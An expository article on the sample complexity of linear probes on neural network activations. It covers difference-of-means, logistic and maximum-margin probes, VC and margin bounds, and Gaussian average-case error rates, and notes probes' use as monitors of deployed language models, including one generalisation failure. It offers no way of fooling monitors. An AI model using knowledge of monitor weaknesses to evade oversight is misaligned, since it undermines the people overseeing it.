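# How many examples a linear probe needs to learn a concept from neural network activations

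## Linear probes and what it means to learn a concept reliably

A linear probe is a simple classifier that detects a human-understandable concept, such as "this statement is false", from the numbers a neural network computes internally. To build one, a researcher collects inputs that have the concept and inputs that lack it, runs the network on all of them, and records the internal numbers. The researcher then fits a weighted sum of those numbers that is high when the concept is present and low when it is absent, without changing the network. Researchers use probes to study what a network represents, but the main use today is monitoring deployed language models. This adds very little computation because the model already produces the numbers as it processes a prompt. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind the misuse-detecting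 probes that Google DeepMind has put into its Gemini models. OpenAI screens much of its agents' activity with probes before using any more resource-intensive check, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*.

The term "probe" comes from image recognition. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a separate linear classifier to each of many layers of an image network and compared these probes to thermometers, which take readings at many places without changing what they measure. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, a probe on the raw pixels misclassified 99% of validation images, while a probe on the last block of layers misclassified 31%. These probes were trained to predict the network's own output classes. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*,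 instead used concepts chosen by the user. To define "striped", an analyst gathers pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, then fits a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart by the network's activations. Kim and colleagues called the resulting direction a concept activation vector (CAV) and used it to test how much stripes matter when the network recognises a zebra.

### From labelled inputs to labelled points

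An activation is the list of d numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input or, in a language model, for one token (a word or part of a word). If we treat the numbers as coordinates, each activation is a point in d-dimensional space, and a labelled input becomes a labelled point. A prompt of many tokens yields many points, and the linear probe that Kramár and colleagues describe scores every token and averages the scores. Other probes use only the last token.

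Real layers are far too wide to draw, so suppose that a layer has just two numbers, and that a researcher wants to detect false statements from four examples:

| Statement | Label | Activation | Score 3x₁ + 2x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid is in Italy | false | (4, 0) | 12 |
| Ice is hotter than steam | false | (4, 6) | 24 |
| Paris is in France | true | (1, 0) | 3 |
| Seven is a prime number | true | (1, 2) | 7 |

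A linear probe consists of a weight for each coordinate and a threshold. It computes the score

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

and reports the concept as present if the score exceeds the threshold. Here the weights are w = (3, 2) and the threshold is 11.5, so the probe gets all four statements right. The points that score exactly 11.5 form a line. In three dimensions they would form a plane, and in d dimensions they form a flat surface of d − 1 dimensions, which people still loosely call the dividing plane. The weight vector stands at right angles to it. If we multiply the weights and the threshold by ten, every decision stays the same, which is why most of the literature cares only about the *direction* of w and ignores its length.

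### Three ways to fit the weights

The simplest method is the difference of means. Average the activations that have the concept, average those that lack it, and subtract:

w = μ̂₊ − μ̂₋

In the example, the two averages are (4, 3) and (1, 1), and their difference gives the weights (3, 2) used in the table. The threshold of 11.5 is the score of the point halfway between the averages. The method optimises a description of the activations. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) explain in *Navigating Neural Space* that the weight vector is the least-squares estimate of how the activation changes when the label changes.

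Logistic regression starts from the labels instead. It converts the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)), where b is minus the threshold, and chooses w and b to minimise

−Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + (λ/2)‖w‖²

with yᵢ = 1 for an example that has the concept and 0 for one that lacks it. It thus looks for weights that make the observed labels as probable as possible, less a charge for large weights that grows with λ. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, analyse probes of this form.

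The maximum-margin classifier, also known as a linear support vector machine, looks for the plane that stays as far as possible from the nearest example. With labels written as yᵢ = +1 and −1, it solves

minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every example i.

The gap between the plane and the nearest example is then 1/‖w‖, so the smallest allowed weights give the widest gap. For the four statements, these weights are w = (2/3, 0), with b = −5/3. The second coordinate has no effect on this probe's output, and the boundary is the line x₁ = 2.5. When no plane separates the classes, the usual version of the method allows some examples to violate the condition but adds a penalty for each violation.

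So two of the methods classify the same four statements perfectly but find directions about 34 degrees apart. As a result, they can classify new statements differently. A fifth statement with activation (2, 4) scores 14 on the difference-of-means probe, which classifies it as false, but it lies on the "true" side of the maximum-margin line.

Logistic regression moves between these two answers as λ changes. Under a very heavy penalty, its direction approaches the difference of means. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, its direction approaches the maximum-margin one if a plane separates the training examples. With no penalty, the weights on separable data grow without limit, and only their direction is meaningful. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) report in *Probing the Probes* that this direction can then depend on the optimiser. Plain stochastic gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin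 direction, but Adam reaches a noticeably different one.

The best method depends on what the probe is for. Activations vary for many reasons unrelated to the concept, and a classifier changes the direction of its weights to cancel that variation if this helps separate the classes. Pahde and colleagues inserted artificial concepts, such as a timestamp, into images, then compared each image with and without the concept to find the true direction of the change in activations. On three datasets and across all 13 convolutional layers of an image network, the maximum-margin weights separated the classes better, while the difference of means lay closer to the true direction. The maximum-margin weights are therefore better for monitoring the concept, and the difference of means is better for editing it out of the network.

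### Measuring a probe and its data

The error rate is the share of inputs that a probe classifies wrongly. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) writes it as the chance of a false alarm times the share of inputs without the concept, plus the chance of a miss times the share with it. When the concept is rare, misses add little to the error rate. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, a probe that never raises an alarm has an error rate of only 0.1%, even though it misses every harmful prompt.

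AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids this problem because it depends only on how the probe ranks the examples. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the table, both false statements score above both true ones, so the AUROC is 1. It would still be 1 with a threshold of 30, although the probe would then call every statement true and be wrong half the time. A high AUROC therefore shows that a good threshold may exist, but not that the chosen threshold is good.

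Two more quantities describe how easy the concept is to read from the activations. The margin, γ, is the smallest distance from any example to the dividing plane. For the four statements, it is 1.5 with the maximum-margin line but only about 0.14 with the difference-of-means line, which passes very close to (4, 0). Doubling every activation also doubles the margin, so the useful measure is the ratio γ/R, where R is the length of the longest activation. Here R is about 7.2, so the highest achievable ratio is about 0.21.

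Separation is the distance between the two class averages relative to the spread within a class. It depends on averages, unlike a margin, which depends on the single worst example and can be destroyed by one wrong label. Two classes whose averages lie 3 units apart are well separated if each class spreads over 1 unit, but badly mixed if each spreads over 5. For classes with the same bell-shaped spread in every direction, the best probe has an error rate of Φ(−s/2), where s is the separation in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The error rate is about 16% at a separation of 2 and about 2% at a separation of 4.

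Activations usually vary more in some directions than in others, and the covariance matrix describes this variation. It is a d-by-d matrix whose diagonal entries give the variance of each coordinate and whose other entries show how pairs of coordinates vary together. In the toy example, the false statements vary a lot in the second coordinate and not at all in the first. In a real layer, some of the variation comes from other concepts, which networks may store along slightly overlapping directions (called superposition).

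### Why the number of dimensions matters

Sample complexity is the smallest number n for which a probe fitted to n random labelled examples has, with probability at least 1 − δ, an error rate of at most ε on new inputs from the same source. The definition needs δ as well as ε because a random draw of training examples may be unrepresentative. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, at least 99 in 100 researchers who each drew their own n examples should get a probe that misclassifies no more than 5% of new inputs. Sample complexity depends on the fitting method and the data. It exists only if some linear probe can reach an error rate of ε, which is impossible when the classes overlap too much, however many examples are labelled.

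Learning a concept reliably from few examples is difficult because a probe has one weight for every dimension. Layers of current language models have thousands of dimensions, and Alain and Bengio noted that the early layers of the image network Inception v3 have a few million. Labelled examples of a concept are much scarcer. Kim and colleagues worked with sets as small as 30 images, and Wenkmann and Garreau report that a typical concept in Broden, a standard collection of labelled images, has about 50.

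When a probe has more weights than training examples, its success on the training set is almost no evidence that it has learned the concept. However two labels are assigned to three points on a sheet of paper, a straight line can separate them, as long as the points do not all lie on one line. Similarly, a hyperplane can separate any such labeling of d + 1 points in d dimensions, barring unlucky alignments, so a probe with thousands of weights can fit a few hundred labels even if they are random. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues fitted probes for 148 visual concepts, each with 50 positive and 50 negative images. Every probe classified all of its training images correctly, but average accuracy on new images was 81%.

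### Three meanings of "reliable"

People call a probe reliable when it makes few errors on new inputs of the same kind as its training examples. The definition of sample complexity uses this sense of reliability, which researchers measure by the error rate or AUROC on held-out examples, labelled inputs from the same source that were not used to fit the probe. Many studies test only this. For example, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, take a probe's success at separating the classes as evidence that the network has learned the concept.

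A probe can also be reliable in the sense that its direction stays the same when it is refitted on a fresh sample. This matters to anyone who interprets the direction or adds it to a network's activations to change the network's behaviour. Held-out accuracy is not evidence of this kind of reliability, because quite different directions can classify the same inputs equally well. One common way to compare the fitted directions is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones; the two probes in the toy example have a similarity of 0.83. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) instead treats the fitted vector as a random quantity and adds up the variances of its entries. Kim and colleagues had already warned that even a randomly chosen set of images produces a concept vector of some sort, and they typically repeated the training 500 times to see whether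 their conclusions held.

In the most demanding sense, a probe has learned a concept reliably only if it also works on new kinds of input. Suppose that most of the false statements in a training set contain the word "not". A probe that has learned to detect negation would do well on held-out statements from that set, and refitting it might give nearly the same direction every time, but it would fail on false statements without the word. Nothing in the original dataset would reveal the mistake. Monitors face this problem constantly because users do not write prompts to match the training data. Kramár and colleagues, for example, found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. Testing for this kind of reliability requires labelled inputs that differ from the training examples in the same ways as the inputs the probe will meet in use.

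## Worst-case theorems: how the number of examples grows with dimension and margin

Mathematicians have proved most about the mildest sense of "reliable", which is making few errors on new inputs from the same source as the training examples. They usually study it as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which goes back to Vapnik and Chervonenkis in the 1970s and Valiant in 1984. "Approximately" refers to the tolerated error ε, and "probably" to the tolerated chance of failure δ. PAC learning makes the earlier definition of sample complexity stricter by requiring the same n to work for every source of data. *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the smallest n at which some learning method succeeds for any distribution of inputs and any classifier in a chosen class that produced the labels. For linear probes,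 the class contains every linear classifier on d numbers. Once ε and δ are chosen, a researcher can therefore work out n from d alone, before running the network on any input. However, n has to be large enough for the worst possible distribution of activations, even if the network never produces it.

### How many points a linear probe can always fit

The key quantity is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of points that a class of classifiers can shatter. A class *shatters* a set of points if, for every way of giving each point one of two labels, some classifier in the class gets all of them right. For linear classifiers with a threshold in d dimensions, the VC dimension is d + 1.

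A linear probe can fit every possible labeling of some set of d + 1 points in d dimensions. One such set consists of the origin and the d points that have a 1 in one coordinate and 0 everywhere else. If the labels are y₀, y₁, …, y_d, each +1 or −1, the probe can use weights wᵢ = yᵢ and add b = y₀/2 to every score. The origin then scores y₀/2, and the i-th of the other points scores yᵢ + y₀/2. Every score has the same sign as its label.

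No set of d + 2 points works. For any such set, look for numbers c₁, …, c_{d+2}, not all zero, that satisfy

Σ cᵢxᵢ = 0 and Σ cᵢ = 0.

These are d + 1 equations (one per coordinate, and one for the sum) in d + 2 unknowns, so a nonzero solution exists. We label each point positive if its cᵢ is above zero and negative otherwise. If a probe got all these labels right, every product cᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) would be zero or positive, and at least one would be strictly positive. But the products add up to w·Σcᵢxᵢ + bΣcᵢ, which is zero, so no such probe exists. In two dimensions, the standard example is the four corners of a square, because no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other.

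The VC dimension of a class of classifiers determines its PAC sample complexity up to constant factors, and this is the main theoretical argument for keeping probes linear. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) shows that an idealised transformer with L layers and W weights, reading T tokens, has a VC dimension of order LW log(TW). With a billion weights, 32 layers and a thousand tokens, that is roughly a trillion, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe on a layer of 4,096 activations.

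### When a perfect probe exists

Suppose first that some linear probe classifies every input correctly. The number of examples needed in the worst case is then of order

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε,

where "of order" means up to a constant factor that does not depend on d, ε or δ. With d = 4,096 and ε = 0.05, and leaving out the constant, d/ε is about 82,000. The confidence level hardly matters. Lowering δ from one in a hundred to one in a million adds fewer than 200 examples.

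We can construct data that needs this many examples. Suppose that activations take only the d + 1 values in the shattered set. One value has probability 1 − 4ε, and the other d values share the remaining 4ε equally. After n = d/(8ε) random examples, about 61% of the rare values have never appeared. The examples contain no information about the labels of those values, because a linear probe can fit any combination of labels. If the labels are random, every learning method gets half of the missing ones wrong on average, so its error rate is about 4ε × 0.61 / 2 = 1.2ε, which is above the target of ε. For d = 4,096 and ε = 0.05, about 10,000 examples are therefore not enough for any method.

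The matching upper bound took much longer to prove. For decades, theorists could only show that (d/ε) log(1/ε) examples, plus the usual term for δ, are enough for any method that makes no training errors. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) removed the extra logarithm with an algorithm that trains many classifiers on carefully chosen parts of the data and takes a majority vote. *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* (Larsen, 2022) proved that bagging does equally well. Bagging is a much simpler and older technique that trains classifiers on random resamples of the data and lets them vote.

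A majority vote of linear probes is not itself a linear probe, so it has no single direction that a researcher could interpret or add to a network's activations. The ordinary maximum-margin classifier does have one, and Bousquet and colleagues proved that it also needs only order (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples. Their proof settled a question that Vapnik and Chervonenkis had raised in 1974. A badly chosen linear probe can still need more examples by a logarithmic factor, even if it fits the training data perfectly.

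### When no perfect probe exists

Often no linear probe is perfect, because the annotators made mistakes, because the two classes overlap, or because the true boundary is curved. In this case ε has to mean *excess* error, the gap between the probe's error rate and that of the best linear probe. The worst-case number of examples rises to order

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε².

The square arises because a slight bias is hard to detect. Suppose two candidate probes disagree about one kind of input, and such inputs are positive with probability either ½ + ε or ½ − ε. Among n such inputs, the share of positives fluctuates by about 1/(2√n) by chance, so it takes about 1/ε² examples to tell the two cases apart. Halving the tolerated excess error therefore quadruples the number of examples. For d = 4,096 and ε = 0.05, d/ε² is about 1.6 million.

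Even perfectly consistent labels do not help in the worst case. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies labels that follow a fixed rule outside the chosen class of classifiers. If two classifiers in the class can disagree on infinitely many inputs, as two linear probes can, a lower bound from 2014 of order log(1/δ)/ε² still holds, and for some classes the full d/ε² lower bound holds too. This is because a complicated rule can look just like noise. For example, if someone fixes the labels of a huge number of rare inputs by tossing a slightly biased coin once for each, every input has a definite label, but a learner who has seen only a few of them still has to estimate the coin's bias.

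Random labeling mistakes can increase the number of examples needed by less than a curved boundary does. If the true rule is linear and each label is wrong with probability at most β, where β is below one half, the number needed is again of order d/((1 − 2β)ε), up to a logarithmic factor. For β = 10%, this is 25% more than d/ε.

Most real concepts probably lie somewhere between a perfect probe and a hopeless one. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (2026) settles how the rate changes in between. If the best linear probe has error rate L*, the smallest excess error that a method can guarantee is of order

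√(L*(d + log(1/δ))/n) + (d + log(1/δ))/n.

Solving for n gives about d(L*/ε² + 1/ε). With d = 4,096 and ε = 0.05, a concept whose best probe errs on 2% of inputs needs about 115,000 examples, while one whose best probe errs on 30% needs about 570,000. The scaling therefore shifts gradually from 1/ε to 1/ε² as L* grows, and a concept with a nearly perfect probe needs only moderately more examples than one with a perfect probe.

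The simplest method these results cover picks the linear probe with the fewest training errors. Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, show that this method is optimal in terms of d and n. When the bound also depends on L*, the method is worse than optimal by only a factor of √ln(1/L*), or about 2 when L* is 1%. But finding the probe with the fewest errors is computationally intractable in high dimensions when no perfect probe exists. Researchers fit logistic regression instead, which minimises a different quantity, so the guarantee does not automatically apply to their probes.

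### A bound without the dimension

The numbers so far are discouraging, but they are calculated without any information about the data. If the two classes are far apart, the number of examples needed may not depend on the dimension at all. The oldest proof of this concerns the perceptron, a learning algorithm that Frank Rosenblatt published in 1958.

The perceptron goes through the examples one at a time, starting from w = 0. For an example x with label y (+1 or −1), it compares the sign of w·x with y. If they agree, it leaves the weights alone. If they disagree, or if the score is exactly zero, it replaces w by w + yx. Assume that no activation is longer than R, and that some vector v of length 1 separates the classes with margin γ, so that y(v·x) ≥ γ for every example. In 1962 Novikoff proved that the perceptron then makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes, however many examples it sees and in whatever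 order. The proof has three steps, which Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2013) set out, in a slightly different order, in *Perceptron Mistake Bounds*:

1. Every mistake moves w towards v. It adds yx to w, which raises v·w by y(v·x), and that is at least γ. After M mistakes, v·w ≥ Mγ.
2. The weights grow slowly. After a mistake, the new squared length is ‖w‖² + 2y(w·x) + ‖x‖². The middle term is zero or negative, because the probe had just got this example wrong, so the squared length rises by at most R². After M mistakes, ‖w‖ ≤ R√M.
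3. Since v has length 1, v·w cannot exceed ‖w‖. Hence Mγ ≤ R√M, which rearranges to M ≤ (R/γ)².

The argument doesn't use the number of dimensions. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that the idea is to bound the weights from above and below at each mistake and compare the two bounds.

The longest activation among the four statements about Madrid, ice, Paris and seven has length 7.2, and the best margin is 1.5, so the bound (R/γ)² is about 23. Subtracting the point (2.5, 3) from every activation leaves the margin the same but shortens the longest activation to about 3.35, which lowers the bound to 5. The separating line then passes through the origin, so the probe needs no threshold. False statements have the label y = +1 because the probe has to detect falsehood. The perceptron starts with w = 0, so it gets the first false statement, at (1.5, −3), wrong and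 adds its activation to the weights, giving w = (1.5, −3). It also gets the second, at (1.5, 3), wrong and moves to w = (3, 0). These weights classify all four statements correctly, so the perceptron stops after two mistakes. If a probe does need a threshold, we can add one by giving every activation an extra coordinate fixed at R, which multiplies the bound by at most four.

To get from mistakes to error rates, suppose that the perceptron makes a single pass through n random examples. Each example is new at the moment when the perceptron classifies it, so the chance of a mistake is exactly the current probe's error rate on new inputs. The expected number of mistakes is therefore the sum of the error rates of the n successive probes, and it cannot exceed (R/γ)². If we pick one of these probes at random, its expected error rate is at most

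(R/γ)² / n.

With R/γ = 10 and ε = 0.05, this gives 2,000 examples, whether the layer has a hundred dimensions or a million.

A guarantee that holds on average is weaker than one that holds with probability 1 − δ, and the general method for converting the first into the second adds a large term to the error bound. In the version that Mohri and Rostamizadeh quote, this term is 6√(log(2(n + 1)/δ)/n). At n = 2,000 and δ = 0.01, it is about 0.48, so the bound is at best barely better than random guessing. Reducing the term to 0.05 takes roughly 256,000 examples. Later work removed the term, so it comes from the proof technique.

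The classes also do not have to be perfectly separable. Mohri and Rostamizadeh show that the perceptron makes at most (R/γ + √H)² mistakes, where H adds up how far the misclassified examples fall short of the margin, in units of γ. An example on the dividing plane contributes 1, and one γ beyond it on the wrong side contributes 2. A few wrong labels therefore only raise the bound. With R/γ = 10, for example, it rises from 100 mistakes when H = 0 to 225 when H = 25.

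### The sharpest margin bounds

Modern results give this kind of guarantee for probes that people actually fit. Hanneke and Kontorovich (2020), in *Stable Sample Compression Schemes*, prove that if the training examples are separable, the maximum-margin classifier has, with probability at least 1 − δ, an error rate of order

((R/γ)² + log(1/δ)) / n.

The same holds for the last probe that the perceptron produces if it cycles through the data until it makes no more mistakes. Both R and γ are measured on the training set, so a researcher can compute the guarantee after fitting. This matters because a probe with enough dimensions always separates its training set. If the probe has memorised random labels on n nearly perpendicular activations, its margin is about R/√n, so (R/γ)²/n is about 1, and the researcher can tell that the fit gives no evidence that the probe learned the concept.

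The bound of Hanneke and Kontorovich applies to two particular methods. Someone who fitted a probe in another way, say by logistic regression, and then noticed that it had a large margin needs a result that covers all linear probes at once. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, give the best possible one. Write L for the share of training examples that lie within γ of the plane or on the wrong side, and scale the activations so that R = 1. Then every linear probe has an error rate of at most L plus a term of order

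√(L·(ln(e/L)/(γ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n)) + ln(eγ²n)/(γ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n.

When L = 0, the square-root term vanishes, leaving the bound for the maximum-margin classifier with an extra logarithmic factor. An earlier lower bound shows that this factor is unavoidable. With R/γ = 10, bringing ln(eγ²n)/(γ²n) below 0.05 takes about 11,500 examples, compared with 2,000 for the maximum-margin classifier. When L is larger, the square-root term dominates and the number of examples grows like 1/ε² again.

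One explanation for why a margin can replace the dimension is that the margin leaves room for distortion. Multiplying every activation by a random matrix that reduces it to k dimensions changes the scores only slightly, by the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, and a change smaller than the margin does not alter any classification. Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020), in *Approximate is Good Enough*, show that k only needs to be of order (R/γ)² log(1/η) to preserve all but a share η of the classifications. With R/γ = 10 and η = 1%, that is a few hundred dimensions instead of 4,096, leaving out the constant. Larsen and Schalburg use the same kind of projection in their proof.

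The VC dimension leads to the same conclusion. If we count only labellings that a probe can produce with margin γ, the perceptron bound implies that no set of more than (R/γ)² points can be shattered. This limit is tight. If k activations of length R are perpendicular, adding them up, each multiplied by its label, gives a probe with margin R/√k whatever the labels are. Probes with margin γ can therefore shatter k = (R/γ)² points if the space has that many dimensions. *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale* (2026) cites the order (R/γ)² as a classical fact. *Margin in Abstract Spaces* (Ashlagi, Livni and colleagues, 2026) describes how recent theorems turn a restricted VC dimension like this one into a sample complexity, by the same formula as before.

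### The smaller of the two numbers

Both kinds of bound hold at once, so a researcher can use whichever is smaller. Hanneke and Kontorovich report matching lower bounds, so the number of examples needed in the worst case depends on the smaller of d and (R/γ)². The margin helps when R/γ is below √d, which is 64 for a layer of 4,096 numbers. For the uncentred toy example, (R/γ)² is 23 and d is 2, so the dimension gives the better guarantee. The table shows the counts for d = 4,096, without constants or the small term for δ.

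| Situation | Order | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect probe, tiny margin | d/ε | 82,000 | 410,000 |
| Perfect probe, R/γ = 10 | (R/γ)²/ε | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| No perfect probe, tiny margin | d/ε² | 1.6 million | 41 million |
| No perfect probe, R/γ = 10 for all but a few examples | (R/γ)²/ε² | 40,000 | 1 million |

Increasing the margin from 1/64 to 1/10 of the longest activation's length reduces the number of labels needed as much as cutting the number of dimensions 40-fold.

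A margin large enough to make the error rate independent of the dimension does not guarantee that a probe will learn the same classifier from each fresh sample. *Borsuk-Ulam and Replicable Learning of Large-Margin Halfspaces* (Blondal, Hatami and colleagues, 2025) covers learners whose output must almost always come from a short list of accurate classifiers. The shortest list that works for every source of data has between d/2 + 1 and d entries, however large the margin is and however many examples the learner sees. For d = 4,096, this means no method can guarantee more than about a 1 in 2,049 chance of returning one particular accurate classifier. Getting similar directions on refitting is a much weaker requirement, and two researchers can avoid the limit by sharing the random numbers that their algorithm uses.

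### Choosing which examples to label

All of these counts assume that the labelled examples are a random sample. If unlabelled inputs are plentiful, a researcher can instead choose which ones to label, which sometimes greatly reduces the number of labels needed. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) gives the textbook case, in which the activation is a single number and the probe is a threshold. Random labelling needs order 1/ε examples to reach error ε, while binary search, which always labels the middle of the remaining gap, needs order log(1/ε). For ε = 0.01, that is about 7 labels instead of 100.

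With two or more dimensions, savings on this scale are impossible in the worst case. Suppose 1/(2ε) equally likely points lie around a circle, and either all of them are negative or exactly one is positive. A straight line can separate any one point from the rest, so a linear probe can fit each of these cases perfectly. The only way to find the positive point is to label the points one by one. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) generalizes this with the "star number", the size of the largest set of labelled points in which any single label could be flipped and a classifier could still fit the whole set perfectly. Choosing which examples to label clearly beats labelling at random when the star number is far below d/ε, but for linear probes in two or more dimensions the star number is infinite. With a rare concept, as with the circle, most of the labelling effort goes into finding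 the first positive examples.

### Using a theorem to size a probing dataset

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, tried to turn this kind of theory into practical advice. They consider a researcher who wants to know which of two probing set-ups is better, for example whether a probe detects verb tense more accurately from one language model than from another. The researcher first runs a small pilot study and measures the difference in accuracy. Half of this difference becomes the tolerated error ε, since two accuracies that are each off by less than that amount cannot swap places. The required number of training examples then follows from a textbook bound for a finite collection of classifiers:

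n = 2 ln(2|F|/δ) / ε²,

where |F| is the number of classifiers in the collection. A linear probe belongs to a finite collection because a computer stores each weight with limited precision, here 32 bits. Zhu and colleagues set δ to one in a hundred million and report that d = 4,096 and ε = 0.05 require about 40,000 examples.

That figure comes from a counting error. A 32-bit weight can take 2³² values, and Zhu and colleagues multiply this by the number of weights, d + 1, to get |F| = 2³² × (d + 1). The weights vary independently, so the correct count is |F| = (2³²)^(d+1) = 2^(32(d+1)). With the published count, ln(2|F|/δ) is 49.6 and the formula gives 39,690 examples, which matches the paper. With the correct count, the logarithm is about 90,900 and the formula gives 72.7 million. Zhu and colleagues also report that 65,536 examples keep the accuracy within 0.039 of the best possible. The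 corrected bound is 1.67, which guarantees nothing because two accuracies can't differ by more than 1.

They checked their recommendations with a power analysis, which estimates how often an experiment would detect a real difference. They drew repeated samples of test predictions, applied McNemar's test, a standard significance test for paired results, and counted how often it found the difference. The usual target is 80%. In one experiment, they compared BERT, an early language model, with a copy they had damaged by training it briefly on scrambled text. The formula's recommendations ranged from 17,000 to 50,000 training examples, depending on the size of the pilot study, but 1,024 were enough. When they compared BERT with simple word vectors, the recommendations ranged from 158,000 to 4.6 million, but 16,384 were enough.

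Every recommendation passed the check, but the check could not have revealed the mistake. It only tests whether a dataset is large enough to tell two probes apart, so any sufficiently large number passes. The corrected formula's recommendations would also pass, but they are far larger than necessary. For the smallest pilot study in the comparison with damaged BERT, the corrected formula gives about 7.9 million examples instead of 22,000, when about a thousand are enough.

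The problem is partly the bound itself, which treats every bit of every weight as a free choice that the data must settle. Each weight therefore counts about 22 times as much as in the VC dimension. Storing the weights with 16 bits would halve the requirement to 36 million, although rounding them would hardly change what the probe does. A loose upper bound can be correct but useless for planning. Here, an error by a factor of about 1,800 went unnoticed because it happened to bring the answer close to the sizes of real datasets.

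### The hardest data and ordinary data

The upper bounds are still useful when a researcher cannot risk making assumptions about the data. They hold for any network, layer and concept, as long as the training examples are a random sample of the inputs the probe will be used on. A researcher with enough labels to satisfy such a bound, including its constants, does not need to know how the activations are distributed.

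The lower bounds are much easier to misread. They establish that about d/ε examples are necessary for some data, and the proof constructs that data from thousands of rare inputs, each with its own direction and a label unrelated to the others. A probe can only memorise these labels one at a time. If a network instead shifts its activations in roughly the same direction whenever a concept is present, every example carries information about all the others. The margin does not capture this well either. When each class forms a bell-shaped cloud, the tails overlap and no margin exists, so the bounds for separable data do not apply, even though the best probe's error rate has a simple formula and can be tiny. The number of labels needed for such data depends on how far apart the clouds are and how they spread, which a theorem that has to hold for every distribution cannot use.

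## Average-case theory: probes built by averaging examples

Average-case theory assumes a particular shape for the two classes, rather than allowing for every possible distribution, and calculates a probe's typical error rate. The simplest useful shape is a pair of round Gaussian clouds, and the simplest probe to analyse is the difference of means. For this combination, the error rate depends only on the dimension, the number of examples and the distance between the clouds.

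### The error rate of a difference-of-means probe

We place the origin halfway between the two class averages, so the positive class has average μ and the negative class has average −μ. Each activation is its class average plus Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every direction. The separation, as defined earlier, is then 2‖μ‖. A researcher labels n examples, half from each class.

1. The estimated direction contains noise. Each class average rests on n/2 examples, so its noise has variance 2/n in every direction. Half the difference between the two averages is w = μ + e, where the noise e has variance 1/n in every direction.
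2. This noise is small in any one direction, but it adds up over d of them. The squared length of e is about d/n. A random vector in many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any fixed vector, so ‖w‖² ≈ ‖μ‖² + d/n.
3. A new positive example is x = μ + z, where z is fresh noise. Its score w·x has an average of w·μ ≈ ‖μ‖² and a standard deviation of ‖w‖.
4. With a threshold of zero, the probe makes a mistake when the noise pushes this score below zero. By symmetry, negative examples have the same error rate:

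error rate ≈ Φ(−‖μ‖² / √(‖μ‖² + d/n)).

In practice, the threshold is the score of the midpoint between the two estimated averages. Noise in that midpoint multiplies the standard deviation by about √(1 + 1/n), which hardly matters beyond a few dozen examples.

For a layer of 4,096 numbers and ‖μ‖ = 2, the formula gives these error rates:

| Examples n | d/n | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41 | 27.5% |
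| 1,000 | 4.1 | 8.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.41 | 2.8% |
| unlimited | 0 | 2.3% |

The last row gives the lowest error any probe can reach, Φ(−‖μ‖), which is above zero because the clouds overlap. The curve bends where d/n equals ‖μ‖², at n = d/‖μ‖², or about 1,000 examples here. Most of w is noise when n is smaller than this, and once n is much larger, more labels reduce the error only slightly.

Solving the formula for n gives the number of examples needed for an error rate of ε:

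n ≈ d z² / (‖μ‖² (‖μ‖² − z²)),

where z is the number of standard deviations that leaves a share ε in the tail (1.645 for 5%). With ‖μ‖ = 2, an error rate of 5% takes about 2,100 examples. The worst-case formula for the same target gives about 276,000, even without its constant.

Doubling ‖μ‖ to 4 cuts the number of examples needed from 2,100 to about 50. This number grows in proportion to d, but for well-separated classes it falls with the fourth power of ‖μ‖. A probe trained on those 50 examples can classify well even though its direction has a cosine similarity of only about 0.4 with μ and would still change considerably with more examples.

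### Unbalanced sets, wrong labels and no labels

Positive examples of a rare concept are often scarce while negative ones are free. If the researcher has n₊ positive and n₋ negative examples, the noise in w is the same as with

4n₊n₋ / (n₊ + n₋)

balanced examples. Fifty of each count as 100. Fifty positive examples and an unlimited supply of negative ones count as 200, so collecting more negatives can at most double the value of the set.

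Random labelling mistakes shrink the difference between the averages without changing its expected direction. If each label is wrong with probability β, a probe built from n examples performs as well as one built from (1 − 2β)²n correctly labelled examples. With a tenth of the labels wrong, the probe therefore needs about 56% more examples.

A more sophisticated fitting method cannot help much in this model. In *Sharp optimal recovery in the two-component Gaussian Mixture Model*, Ndaoud (2018) derived the same ratio, ‖μ‖²/√(‖μ‖² + d/n), as the measure of how hard the problem is. He proved that when nothing is known about the direction of μ, no method can guarantee an error rate much below the one this ratio gives. A method could do better with extra knowledge, for instance that only a few coordinates differ between the classes.

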